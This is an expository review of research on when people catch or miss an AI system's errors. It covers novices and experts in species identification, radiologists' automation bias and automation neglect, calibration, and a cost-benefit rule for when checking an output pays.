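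Participants without feedback could sometimes tell when the chatbot was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Yet they relied on the bad chatbot just as much at the end. Disagreeing with an answer is evidently not enough to make people lower their opinion of the system. They also have to be sure that they are right, as the entomologists looking at mislabelled insects presumably often were.

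Confidence also mattered in individual conversations. Pooling their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth gave a chatbot an advantage of about 1 percentage point when people were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. Almost all of this came from people whose first answer was right, who were harder to mislead the more confident they were.

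People can also overreact to the errors they find. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Ragan (2026) had users correct a system's outputs. On tasks with an objectively right answer, giving corrections lowered users' trust in the system and their estimates of its accuracy, whether or not it then improved. Like the entomologists who encountered errors first, these users saw the system's errors but did not adjust well when it later succeeded.

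### When experts cannot see the difference either

Domain knowledge helps people notice errors only if it applies to the evidence in front of them. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (2016), Austen, Bindemann and colleagues tested seven bumblebee experts and 40 non-experts, half of whom had a background in nature conservation. Participants went through 20 pairs of bumblebee drawings from two field guides three times. For each pair, they said whether the drawings showed the same species or different species, or said they didn't know.

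The experts could name 20.7 British bumblebee species on average, while both groups of non-experts averaged less than one. But the experts were only about as accurate as the non-experts. They got 56% of the pairs right, and all three groups scored between 54% and 57%. The experts gave the same answer across the three rounds more often, including when it was wrong.

The experts also seemed more cautious, saying "don't know" on 11% of trials compared with under 5% for the non-experts. With only seven experts, that difference was not statistically significant, but across all participants "don't know" answers became more common with years of experience. This caution could help people check an AI even when they are no more accurate, because someone who recognises that a picture doesn't settle the matter is more likely to look for other evidence.

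The task closely resembles a common way of checking an AI, which is to look up the suggested species and see whether the picture matches, though the experiment itself involved no AI. When the two drawings showed different species, participants said so only 43% to 49% of the time. When the drawings showed the same species, 61% to 70% of answers were right. If a user of a bee identification app flagged 45% of its wrong names and 30% of its right ones, they would flag about 15 of 40 identifications from an app that is right 47.5% of the time, and about 13 of 40 from an app that is right 90% of the time. The user would need a great many identifications to tell the two apps apart, even though the first makes five times as many errors.

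Field-guide drawings leave out much of what experts normally use, including the behaviour, flight period and identification keys that Austen and colleagues mention. The result might have been different with live bees. Experiments on AI identification of mushrooms also found no effect of domain knowledge. The entomologists in Nourani and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, could use more of their knowledge because they had high-quality photographs and some of the animals were easy to identify.

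Experts may also misjudge which identifications are difficult. *Using Bumble Bee Watch to investigate the accuracy and perception* predicted that bumblebee experts would be better than ordinary users of a recording website at ranking species by how hard they are to identify from photographs. It did not clearly find this, and the experts generally rated species as easier than the users did. The expert identifications that researchers use to score non-experts may themselves be wrong. According to *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs*, most studies compare the public's identifications with an expert's and assume that the expert is right, but there is little research on how often experts err.

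### People who overrate their knowledge

In the bumblebee experiment, every expert rated their identification skill higher than every non-expert did. These self-ratings matched how many species people could name, but not how well they could tell the drawings apart. People can thus be right about how much they know and still be poor at judging whether that knowledge will help them check a particular output.

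People who do badly at a task tend to overestimate their performance the most, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether this affects how much people rely on AI. Its 249 participants answered difficult logic questions with four options each. After answering each question, they saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set, and after each set participants estimated how many they had got right. The table gives results for the first set.

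| Participant's estimate of own score | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% |

People who overrated themselves followed the AI less and scored below the 67% they would have got by accepting all its answers. The novices in Nourani and colleagues' study instead followed the AI too much. A plausible reason for the difference is that people who know they lack knowledge of a subject tend to defer to the AI, while those who wrongly think they are good at it trust themselves. He and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a task said they trusted an intelligent assistant more but relied on it less.

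However, the figures in the table may exaggerate the effect of overconfidence. Participants estimated their scores after seeing the advice, and He and colleagues grouped them by the difference between their estimated and actual scores. Anyone who rejected good advice got a lower score, which made them more likely to land in the "too high" group. Poor use of the AI could therefore be a cause of the apparent overconfidence as well as a result of it. Asking people to rate their skill before they saw any advice would avoid this problem.

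He and colleagues also gave some participants a four-question tutorial that revealed the right answers and explained their mistakes. The average error in participants' estimates of their own scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overrated themselves handled disagreements with the AI somewhat better afterwards, though the improvement fell just short of the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Those who had underrated themselves got worse, and their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made this group feel superior to the AI. But people chosen for unusually high or low scores on six questions tend to score closer to average on the next six anyway. The tutorial also made no significant difference to participants as a whole.

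Using an AI can distort people's view of their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison group on questions from the American law school admission test, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The usual pattern, in which weak performers overestimate most, shrank or disappeared. People normally judge their skill partly by the quality of what they produce, and with a capable AI even a beginner's work can look good. Researchers who want to know whether domain knowledge helps people catch errors should therefore test that knowledge, as Austen and colleagues did, instead of asking people to rate it.

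### When is it reasonable for a novice to defer?

Real novices can gain from deferring to an AI, as did the invented user A, who got more answers right by accepting everything the AI said than they would have alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, gave 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors from an online panel a short training module, then asked them to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. The AI advising them was right 80% of the time. When participants saw its verdict without an explanation, the non-tutors misjudged 75.5% of the cases the AI got wrong, and the tutors 66.0%. Of the cases the AI got right, the non-tutors misjudged 13.4% and the tutors 20.6%.

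Because the AI was usually right, deferring to it helped. Per 100 judgements overall, the non-tutors got about six more right than the tutors in cases where the AI was right, and about two fewer in cases where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 70.3% for the tutors, and this difference was statistically significant when Chen and colleagues averaged over all the conditions. Neither group was as accurate as the AI. The tutors had the confidence to overrule the AI, but they are a weak example of expertise because without any AI they did no better than the non-tutors (69.6% for tutors and 71.4% for non-tutors).

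By the earlier algebra, on a yes-or-no question where both kinds of mistake do equal harm, rejecting the answers one doubts leads to more correct decisions than accepting every answer only if (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *af*. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the user must be more than nine times as likely to doubt a wrong answer as a right one. The imaginary bee identifier, who doubts 45% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, should follow their doubts only if the AI's accuracy is below 60%. When there are many possible answers and the user must give one, they need to be even better at telling wrong answers from right ones, because rejecting a wrong name doesn't supply the right one. Doubt can still be a good reason to look for more evidence, especially if an error would do serious harm.

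Philosophers have a similar argument about human experts. Preemptionism holds that when an authority is reliably better than you at a subject, its judgement should replace your own reasons rather than be weighed against them, because adding a worse judge's opinion to a better one's tends to reduce accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that this view is appealing, particularly for a layperson with no views on the matter, but rejects it as a general policy for AI because an authority may not have considered something the user knows. An AI also gives fewer signs of trouble, such as hesitation or self-doubt, than a struggling human expert, so users may come to think it infallible.

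Lange's alternative is to defer by default to a system with demonstrated reliability, but to hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- the user has evidence that the system probably did not take into account

A novice can sometimes recognise that an AI may be wrong without being able to judge the answer itself. If the bird identification app Merlin reports a Hairy Woodpecker while its user can see a red squirrel calling, the user has evidence the app lacks and doesn't need to know anything about woodpeckers to use it. Comparing the app with a second authority also requires little knowledge. Bias and recurring errors are much harder for novices to notice, so they usually depend on someone else to report them.

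People without domain knowledge also depend on others to know how much to trust an AI by default. The insect classifier was right only 47.5% of the time, but it was probably still better at naming species than most of the novices who saw it, so accepting its best guess was reasonable if they simply wanted a name. However, they overestimated its accuracy, which would matter if they had to decide whether to pay for an expert or treat a crop. Experience with the classifier could not correct that mistake. They would have needed a published accuracy figure or the opinion of someone able to check the labels.

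## Does professional expertise protect against wrong AI advice?

The novices in the insect experiment knew too little to notice their classifier's mistakes. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, do have this kind of knowledge in their field, and their experience ranges from a few months to several decades. Researchers can attach wrong suggestions to images whose correct reading they know, then see which radiologists follow the suggestions. In most of these experiments, experience protected radiologists partly but seldom completely.

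### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale that records how suspicious a breast image looks and guides follow-up. The system suggested the right category for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and a wrong category for 12 of the other 40.

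| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram looked.

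These figures compare the radiologists' accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, but not their accuracy without suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, for example, right suggestions raised their score by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. The design also encouraged trust, because the system made no mistakes in the training cases. It then got 30% of the remaining cases wrong.

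### False alarms and missed disease

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested real errors made by a commercial product. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one in the brain can burst and cause severe disability or death. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Three were trainees with a year or less of brain imaging experience, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified brain imaging specialists.

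In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The table shows how readers rated these false alarms, with 30 ratings per group.

| Readers | "Certainly no aneurysm", without AI | "Certainly no aneurysm", with AI | Follow-up MRI scans recommended, without AI | Follow-up MRI scans recommended, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
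| **Moderately experienced** | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| **Very experienced** | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The false alarms strongly affected the trainees but had no clear effect on the specialists. Each group had only three people, so this result can't establish that specialists in general are immune. Doctors may also act on a mark they know is probably wrong. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted that there was an aneurysm.

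Many of the readers assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. AuntMinnie's radiology news article *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham that suggests this confidence is risky. Ten mammography readers assessed cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intensively when using the tool.

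On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, the same readers gave the all-clear more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%).

Expertise may be more useful against false alarms than against misses because a false alarm marks a place on the image. A specialist who looks there can recognise a harmless loop in an artery. When the software misses something, there is no mark to examine, so expertise helps only if the specialist still searches the whole image as carefully as they would without the software. However, the Nottingham team always tested the readers without AI first, so some of the change could come from reading the images a second time.

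### Specialists and other doctors given the same advice

Comparing doctors from different fields gives a larger contrast in expertise than comparing radiologists with one another. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases from an X-ray, a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

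| Result on the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| **Misled both times** | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| **Misled once** | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| **Never misled** | 28.3% | 17.3% |

These shares imply that, when given a wrong suggestion, the radiologists made a wrong diagnosis about 50% of the time and the other doctors about 62% of the time. Gaube and colleagues counted any wrong diagnosis on these cases, so the figures include mistakes that a doctor might have made without the advice.

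Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who were wrong both times "susceptible". But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being wrong on each case, about 25% would be wrong twice and 25% not at all, which is close to what happened. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that some radiologists are always gullible and others always critical. Testing that would require giving each person many more than two wrong suggestions.

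The radiologists were better judges of the advice than their diagnoses suggest. They rated wrong advice 1.00 points lower in quality than accurate advice, while the other doctors rated it 0.40 points lower. Doctors in both groups were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. Some may have suspected that the advice was wrong without being sure enough to overrule it.

Radiologists also rated advice 0.53 points lower when it was labeled as coming from AI. The other doctors rated it 0.22 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap between 0.53 and 0.22 could also be due to chance, so these results don't show that only experts dislike AI advice. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists seem to have used the AI's advice about as much as a colleague's, even though they rated it lower.

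More recent work found a similar benefit from expertise when the advice came from a language model, which can give reasons for its diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with suggestions and written reasons from OpenAI models. Greater expertise multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 0.54, which would turn a 50% chance of acceptance into 35%. Better-written reasons multiplied those odds by 1.71. In one case, the model misidentified a chest tumour but supported its answer with a persuasive description of the scan, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

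### Who gains from a real system?

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists and found no relationship between experience and how much a radiologist gained or lost from using AI. One might expect such a relationship if experienced doctors resist errors better.

The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions. Yu and colleagues compared these estimates with the average of five specialists' estimates. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from an increase in error of about 1.3 points to a decrease of about 1.4. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict this effect. When the researchers used all three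 to select the half of radiologists most likely to benefit, that half improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09.

Radiologists' skill did not reliably predict how much they benefited from AI either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another to avoid regression to the mean, which also complicates research on people who overrate themselves. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, with an average error of 10 points, but luck gives one an error of 12 and the other an error of 8 on the cases they read without AI. If both have an error of 9.5 with AI, the first appears to have gained 2.5 points and the second to have lost 1.5, so AI seems to help weak radiologists and harm strong ones. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, they found a strong but false relationship.

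The accuracy of the AI's prediction did matter. When it was within 20 points of the specialists' estimate, AI assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points away, assistance increased their error by 16.8 points. But the first figure is based on 176,130 assessments and the second on only 371.

This rarity is one reason Yu and colleagues' result can be consistent with the experiments that planted errors. By Dratsch and colleagues' figures, very experienced radiologists would rate about 9.5 percentage points more mammograms correctly than inexperienced ones when 30% of the AI's suggestions are wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists responded to each kind of suggestion as before, the gap would be 3.8 points, even though experience would matter just as much for each patient with a wrong suggestion.

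Another reason is that beginners may both gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice than experts do. For example, an AI system might be right 90% of the time. Its right advice might raise a beginner's accuracy by 10 percentage points and an expert's by 6, while its wrong advice might lower the beginner's by 40 and the expert's by 4. Both would gain 5 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 for the beginner, and 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 for the expert). A study of average gains would find no difference between them, even though wrong advice lowers the beginner's accuracy ten times as much.

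The studies also differed in how experienced their participants were. The trainees in the aneurysm study had at most a year's experience of brain imaging. Yu and colleagues split a group of working radiologists at six years of experience, by which point most had probably learned to recognise common findings. If doctors learn most of what protects them early in their careers, comparing doctors with four and twelve years of experience would reveal much less than comparing doctors with six months and twelve years.

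### Experience, skill and knowing one's limits

Years of experience are only a rough guide to skill. A radiologist can spend twenty years reading mostly one kind of scan, or repeat the same mistake for years without being corrected. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall, but years of experience did not predict who would accept both wrong suggestions. Each person received only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

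Knowledge of AI did not clearly substitute for medical skill. Yu and colleagues' result on previous use of AI tools supports this, as does a trial discussed in *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. In that trial, wrong advice from a model still misled doctors trained in AI.

Doctors' awareness of their own limits may matter as well as their skill. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked participants recruited online to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. AI helped participants with low ability more, but among those of equal ability, it helped people with accurate beliefs about their own ability more. Those who knew they had low ability gained the most.

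Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the same idea to radiologists. He used data from the experiment that Yu and colleagues had analysed, but included all 227 available radiologists and scored each judgement as right or wrong. He then compared each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy. For a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, the gap is smaller if their average confidence is 91% than if it is 97%. Researchers call a small gap good calibration, which here refers to confidence in one's own judgement, not trust in the AI.

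Martin found only an uncertain relationship between radiologists' low accuracy and their gains from AI when he didn't account for calibration. The relationship doubled in size when he did. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. The relationship with accuracy probably looked smaller at first because less accurate radiologists also tended to be worse calibrated. They had more to gain from AI but were worse at knowing when they needed it, and the two effects partly cancelled out.

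This would fit with He and colleagues' finding that people who overrated their performance on logic questions were less willing to follow an AI's advice. But the effects are small, and the evidence for calibration is not very robust. The relationship was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration in another common way or analyzed only a subgroup of 140 radiologists. Martin also measured gains from a mixture of right and wrong advice, so the result does not show that well-calibrated radiologists are better at rejecting wrong advice.

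AI support can also change how well radiologists' confidence matches their accuracy. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 8 of 11 radiologists met the researchers' standard for well-matched confidence with AI support, compared with only 2 of 11 without it. This may be because doctors have good reason to be more confident when a good model agrees with them and less confident when it disagrees.

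### Experts who give AI too little weight

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and discount good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the original experiment behind the analyses by Yu and colleagues and by Martin, so the three papers are not independent evidence. The AI system's predictions about two broad types of chest abnormality were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to those predictions, but did not make the estimates more accurate on average.

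To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI and to their own reading. The model uses odds, which are the probability that a patient has a condition divided by the probability that they don't:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. *b* is the weight a person gives this evidence, and *d* is the weight they give their own reading. Both equal 1 when someone combines the evidence correctly. The researchers call it automation neglect when *b* is less than *d*, meaning that the person gives the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. For the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

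Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of an abnormality, so the odds are 1, and the AI then provides independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 9. The radiologist should now think the chance is 90%. A radiologist with the average weights would adjust far too little, multiplying the odds by only 9 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.8, and arriving at 64%.

Automation neglect alone should not make anyone less accurate, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. But the AI's predictions made the radiologists less accurate in some cases, particularly when the predictions were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a second mistake, in which the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own assessment even though both came partly from the same X-ray. If a shadow has already made a radiologist suspect disease,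 and the same shadow raises the AI's predicted probability of disease, the prediction adds less new information than it seems to.

Ignoring this overlap can lead radiologists to change their estimates in the wrong direction. When the AI gave an abnormality a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, though they would have lowered them if they had properly accounted for what they had already seen in the X-ray. The AI's predictions helped most when it was confident that there was no abnormality, or when the radiologist was uncertain.

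The radiologists had good reason not to defer to the AI completely. The AI's predictions used only the X-ray, while in half of the conditions the radiologists could also read the patient's clinical history, which made their estimates more accurate. The best possible combination of AI and human judgement would have outperformed 86% of radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. But the radiologists combined the two badly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital would do better to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions.

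That recommendation depends on the AI system as well as the doctors. The AI was a research model from 2019, and with a more accurate one, doctors would lose more accuracy by giving its advice too little weight. The experiment also measured accuracy by closeness to the opinion of five specialists. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so a radiologist who disagreed with both the AI and the specialists may sometimes have been right.

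The same habit can lead radiologists to follow wrong advice, as they did in some experiments, and to ignore good advice, as they did in another. A radiologist who always moves part of the way towards the AI's prediction moves too little when it is right and too far when it is wrong. Telling such a radiologist to trust AI more would help when the AI is right but do harm when it is wrong. To reduce both errors, radiologists need to tell which predictions deserve more weight, and expertise seems to help them do this only to some extent.

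The experiments also presented advice differently. Dratsch and colleagues' system suggested a single category, which a radiologist could adopt as given. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw probabilities and gave their own, which makes partial agreement easier. They had also looked at 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand and could have noticed some of its weaknesses.

### Gaining from right advice and resisting wrong advice

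Reviews of AI in medical imaging usually report that less experienced doctors benefit most. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) combined results from studies in which the same kinds of readers assessed images with and without AI. Sensitivity is the share of cancers readers detected, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared.

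| Readers' experience | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 5 years** | 62% | 77% | 88% | 91% |
| **5 to 9 years** | 63% | 77% | 79% | 89% |
| **10 years or more** | 77% | 85% | 88% | 93% |

With AI, the least experienced readers detected about as many cancers as the most experienced readers did without it. But unlike Yu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues had to compare groups from different studies, which covered different cancers and AI systems. Many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience, and the uncertainty around each figure is large. The review therefore suggests, but does not establish, that beginners benefit more.

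Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026), in *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, also concluded that trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists gained most from AI, while experienced radiologists improved only a little. AI was good at finding hip fractures and most fractures of the arms and legs, but it produced more false alarms for ribs and wrists and was less reliable than senior radiologists for fractures of the neck and spine. A junior doctor who has learned to trust the software on hips could therefore accept a wrong result for a neck injury. To avoid this, the doctor needs either the skill to read the X-ray or the knowledge that the software is less reliable for necks.

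The aneurysm study shows that people who benefit greatly from AI can also be very vulnerable to its errors. With AI, the trainees' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the specialists had little room to improve. But the trainees' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although a fall of that size could be due to chance in such a small study. Accepting the software's marks helped the trainees find aneurysms they would have missed, but also led them to report some that did not exist.

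Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends partly on how common the disease is. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. If trainees performed as they did in the study when reading scans of 1,000 people, they would find all 20 aneurysms with AI, compared with about 14 without it, but would raise false alarms about 147 more healthy people. The actual number of extra false alarms would probably be much lower, because the researchers chose scans so that the software had raised a false alarm on half of them. Still, a study with many diseased patients can make trainees' trust in AI look more useful than it would be in routine screening.

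Beginners do not always follow AI closely. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten trainee radiologists rate mammograms without AI, then rate them again four weeks later with both the AI's output and their own earlier ratings. The trainees changed only 9.7% of their ratings. In the first round they rated as suspicious 72% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, and in the second round 82%. Seeing their earlier ratings may have made them less likely to follow the AI. The study also had no group that looked again without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

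Large trials in ordinary practice are more encouraging than the experiments with planted errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, found 5.0. Specificity was the same in both groups. He found that the evidence of harm from relying on AI came from small studies or ones with weaker designs. The Swedish trial shows that AI can improve screening overall even if it sometimes misleads radiologists, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors they caught.

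Expertise may also protect doctors less if they come to depend on AI. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who began routinely using AI during colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera, to spot growths that can turn into cancer. When they later worked without it, they found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. If AI was the cause, even experienced doctors may need regular practice without it to remain able to catch its mistakes.

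## When do stakes, difficulty and effort lead people to check?

A radiologist who is able to spot an AI's mistake still has to look for it, and looking takes time that could go to another patient. A simple rule illustrates the trade-off, though people rarely have exact numbers to put into it. Checking an output pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *c* is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average.

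People with domain knowledge have a better idea of which outputs are likely to be wrong (*p*), their checks reveal more errors (*d*), and they usually need less effort to check (*c*) because they know where to look. Context determines how much harm an error would do (*L*). It also determines much of *c*, because it affects how much time and evidence the person has.

### Two bird records and a mushroom

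Suppose an identification app is wrong one time in ten. A false bird record causes 10 units of harm, while eating a poisonous mushroom causes 10,000.

| | *p* | *d* | *L* | *c* | Average loss prevented by checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Birder with a bird record** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Novice with a bird record** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Novice with a mushroom to eat** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 1 | 300 |

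The birder should check, because the benefit of a check is 0.9 and the effort is 0.2. The novice is better off not checking, even if that looks careless, because the novice's checks reveal so little that the effort is more than three times the benefit.

For the mushroom, the novice's check is worth far more than the effort it takes, but it misses seven errors in ten. If the novice eats the mushroom whenever the check finds nothing wrong, the remaining expected loss is 0.1 × 0.7 × 10,000, or 700. Unless the meal is worth that much, the right choice is not to use the app's answer at all. Even a person who catches 90% of errors would have an expected loss of 100. If the meal is worth 10, the check has to catch about 99% of errors before eating the mushroom makes sense.

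A better estimate of *p* can also change the decision. In the earlier example of the two vireos, the app was wrong in 5% of cases overall, but in 72% of its reports of the rarer Philadelphia Vireo. A novice who knows only the overall figure has no reason to check such a report, since 0.05 × 0.3 × 10 is 0.15. The same novice should check after learning the 72% figure, even with no more skill, because 0.72 × 0.3 × 10 is about 2.2.

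Plant identification apps show how much *p* can vary in practice. In *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues (2026) tested two apps on photographs of 119 species in Alberta, Canada. Flora Incognita identified 79.2% correctly and iNaturalist 66.5%. Earlier research suggests that experts identify 90% to 95% correctly. Both apps did better on grasses and similar plants when the photograph showed reproductive parts such as flowers. A botanist who photographs a grass without flowers therefore has a reason to doubt the app's answer, but a beginner may not know that flowers matter.

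The rule also leaves out the losses from false alarms. If the novice birdwatcher also wrongly rejects 30% of correct names, and each lost record counts as a loss of 1 unit, those rejections add a loss of 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.27. That cancels nearly all of the 0.3 that the check saves, even if checking takes no effort.

People's stated reasons for checking resemble the terms of the rule. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Participants were more likely to verify an answer if an error would matter more, if the answer seemed illogical, or if they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. These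 are self-reports, though, and people may check less often than they say.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar cost-benefit account in five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that over-reliance is often a strategic choice people make when the alternative takes too much effort for too little reward.

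Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Tracing a path through a maze requires no domain knowledge, so anyone with enough patience could discover that a suggestion was wrong. This made it possible to vary the effort of checking without changing whether people could do it.

When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, which made checking easier because the route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes but made no difference on small ones, presumably because small mazes took little effort to solve anyway. Giving the same route as a written list of directions ("left, up, right") did no better than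 giving no explanation. The list contained all the information needed to find the error, but readers had to match each word to a step in the maze.

In the most obvious version, the rest of the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people took part in that version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

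These results support the parts of the rule about effort and loss. They are weaker evidence about checking itself, because the researchers measured which answers people accepted. Someone who chose a wrong exit on a large maze might have followed the AI without checking, or might have tried to check and lost their way.

Difficulty probably makes checks less effective as well as harder to do. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, 86% of participants thought they could verify the AI's answer to a simple problem, but only 68% thought so for a difficult one. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI answers that combined material from documents into a list or summary. People accepted these answers more often if a language model had supplied an explanation than if they had only the document. The researchers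 suggest participants may have been avoiding the effort of validating the answers.

People can check more selectively if they know which answers are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw how uncertain a language model was about its answer reported searching the internet for 51% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. Participants without this information did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. The information thus helped people judge which answers were likely to be wrong, but they still did not search for about half of the wrong ones.

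### Time pressure

Under a deadline, each minute spent checking one case leaves less time for the next. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues studied this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), using logic puzzles in which participants chose medicines for sick aliens. The symptoms and treatment rules were on the screen, so participants had everything they needed to check the AI's recommendation. Some saw the recommendation first, while others saw it only after giving their own answer.

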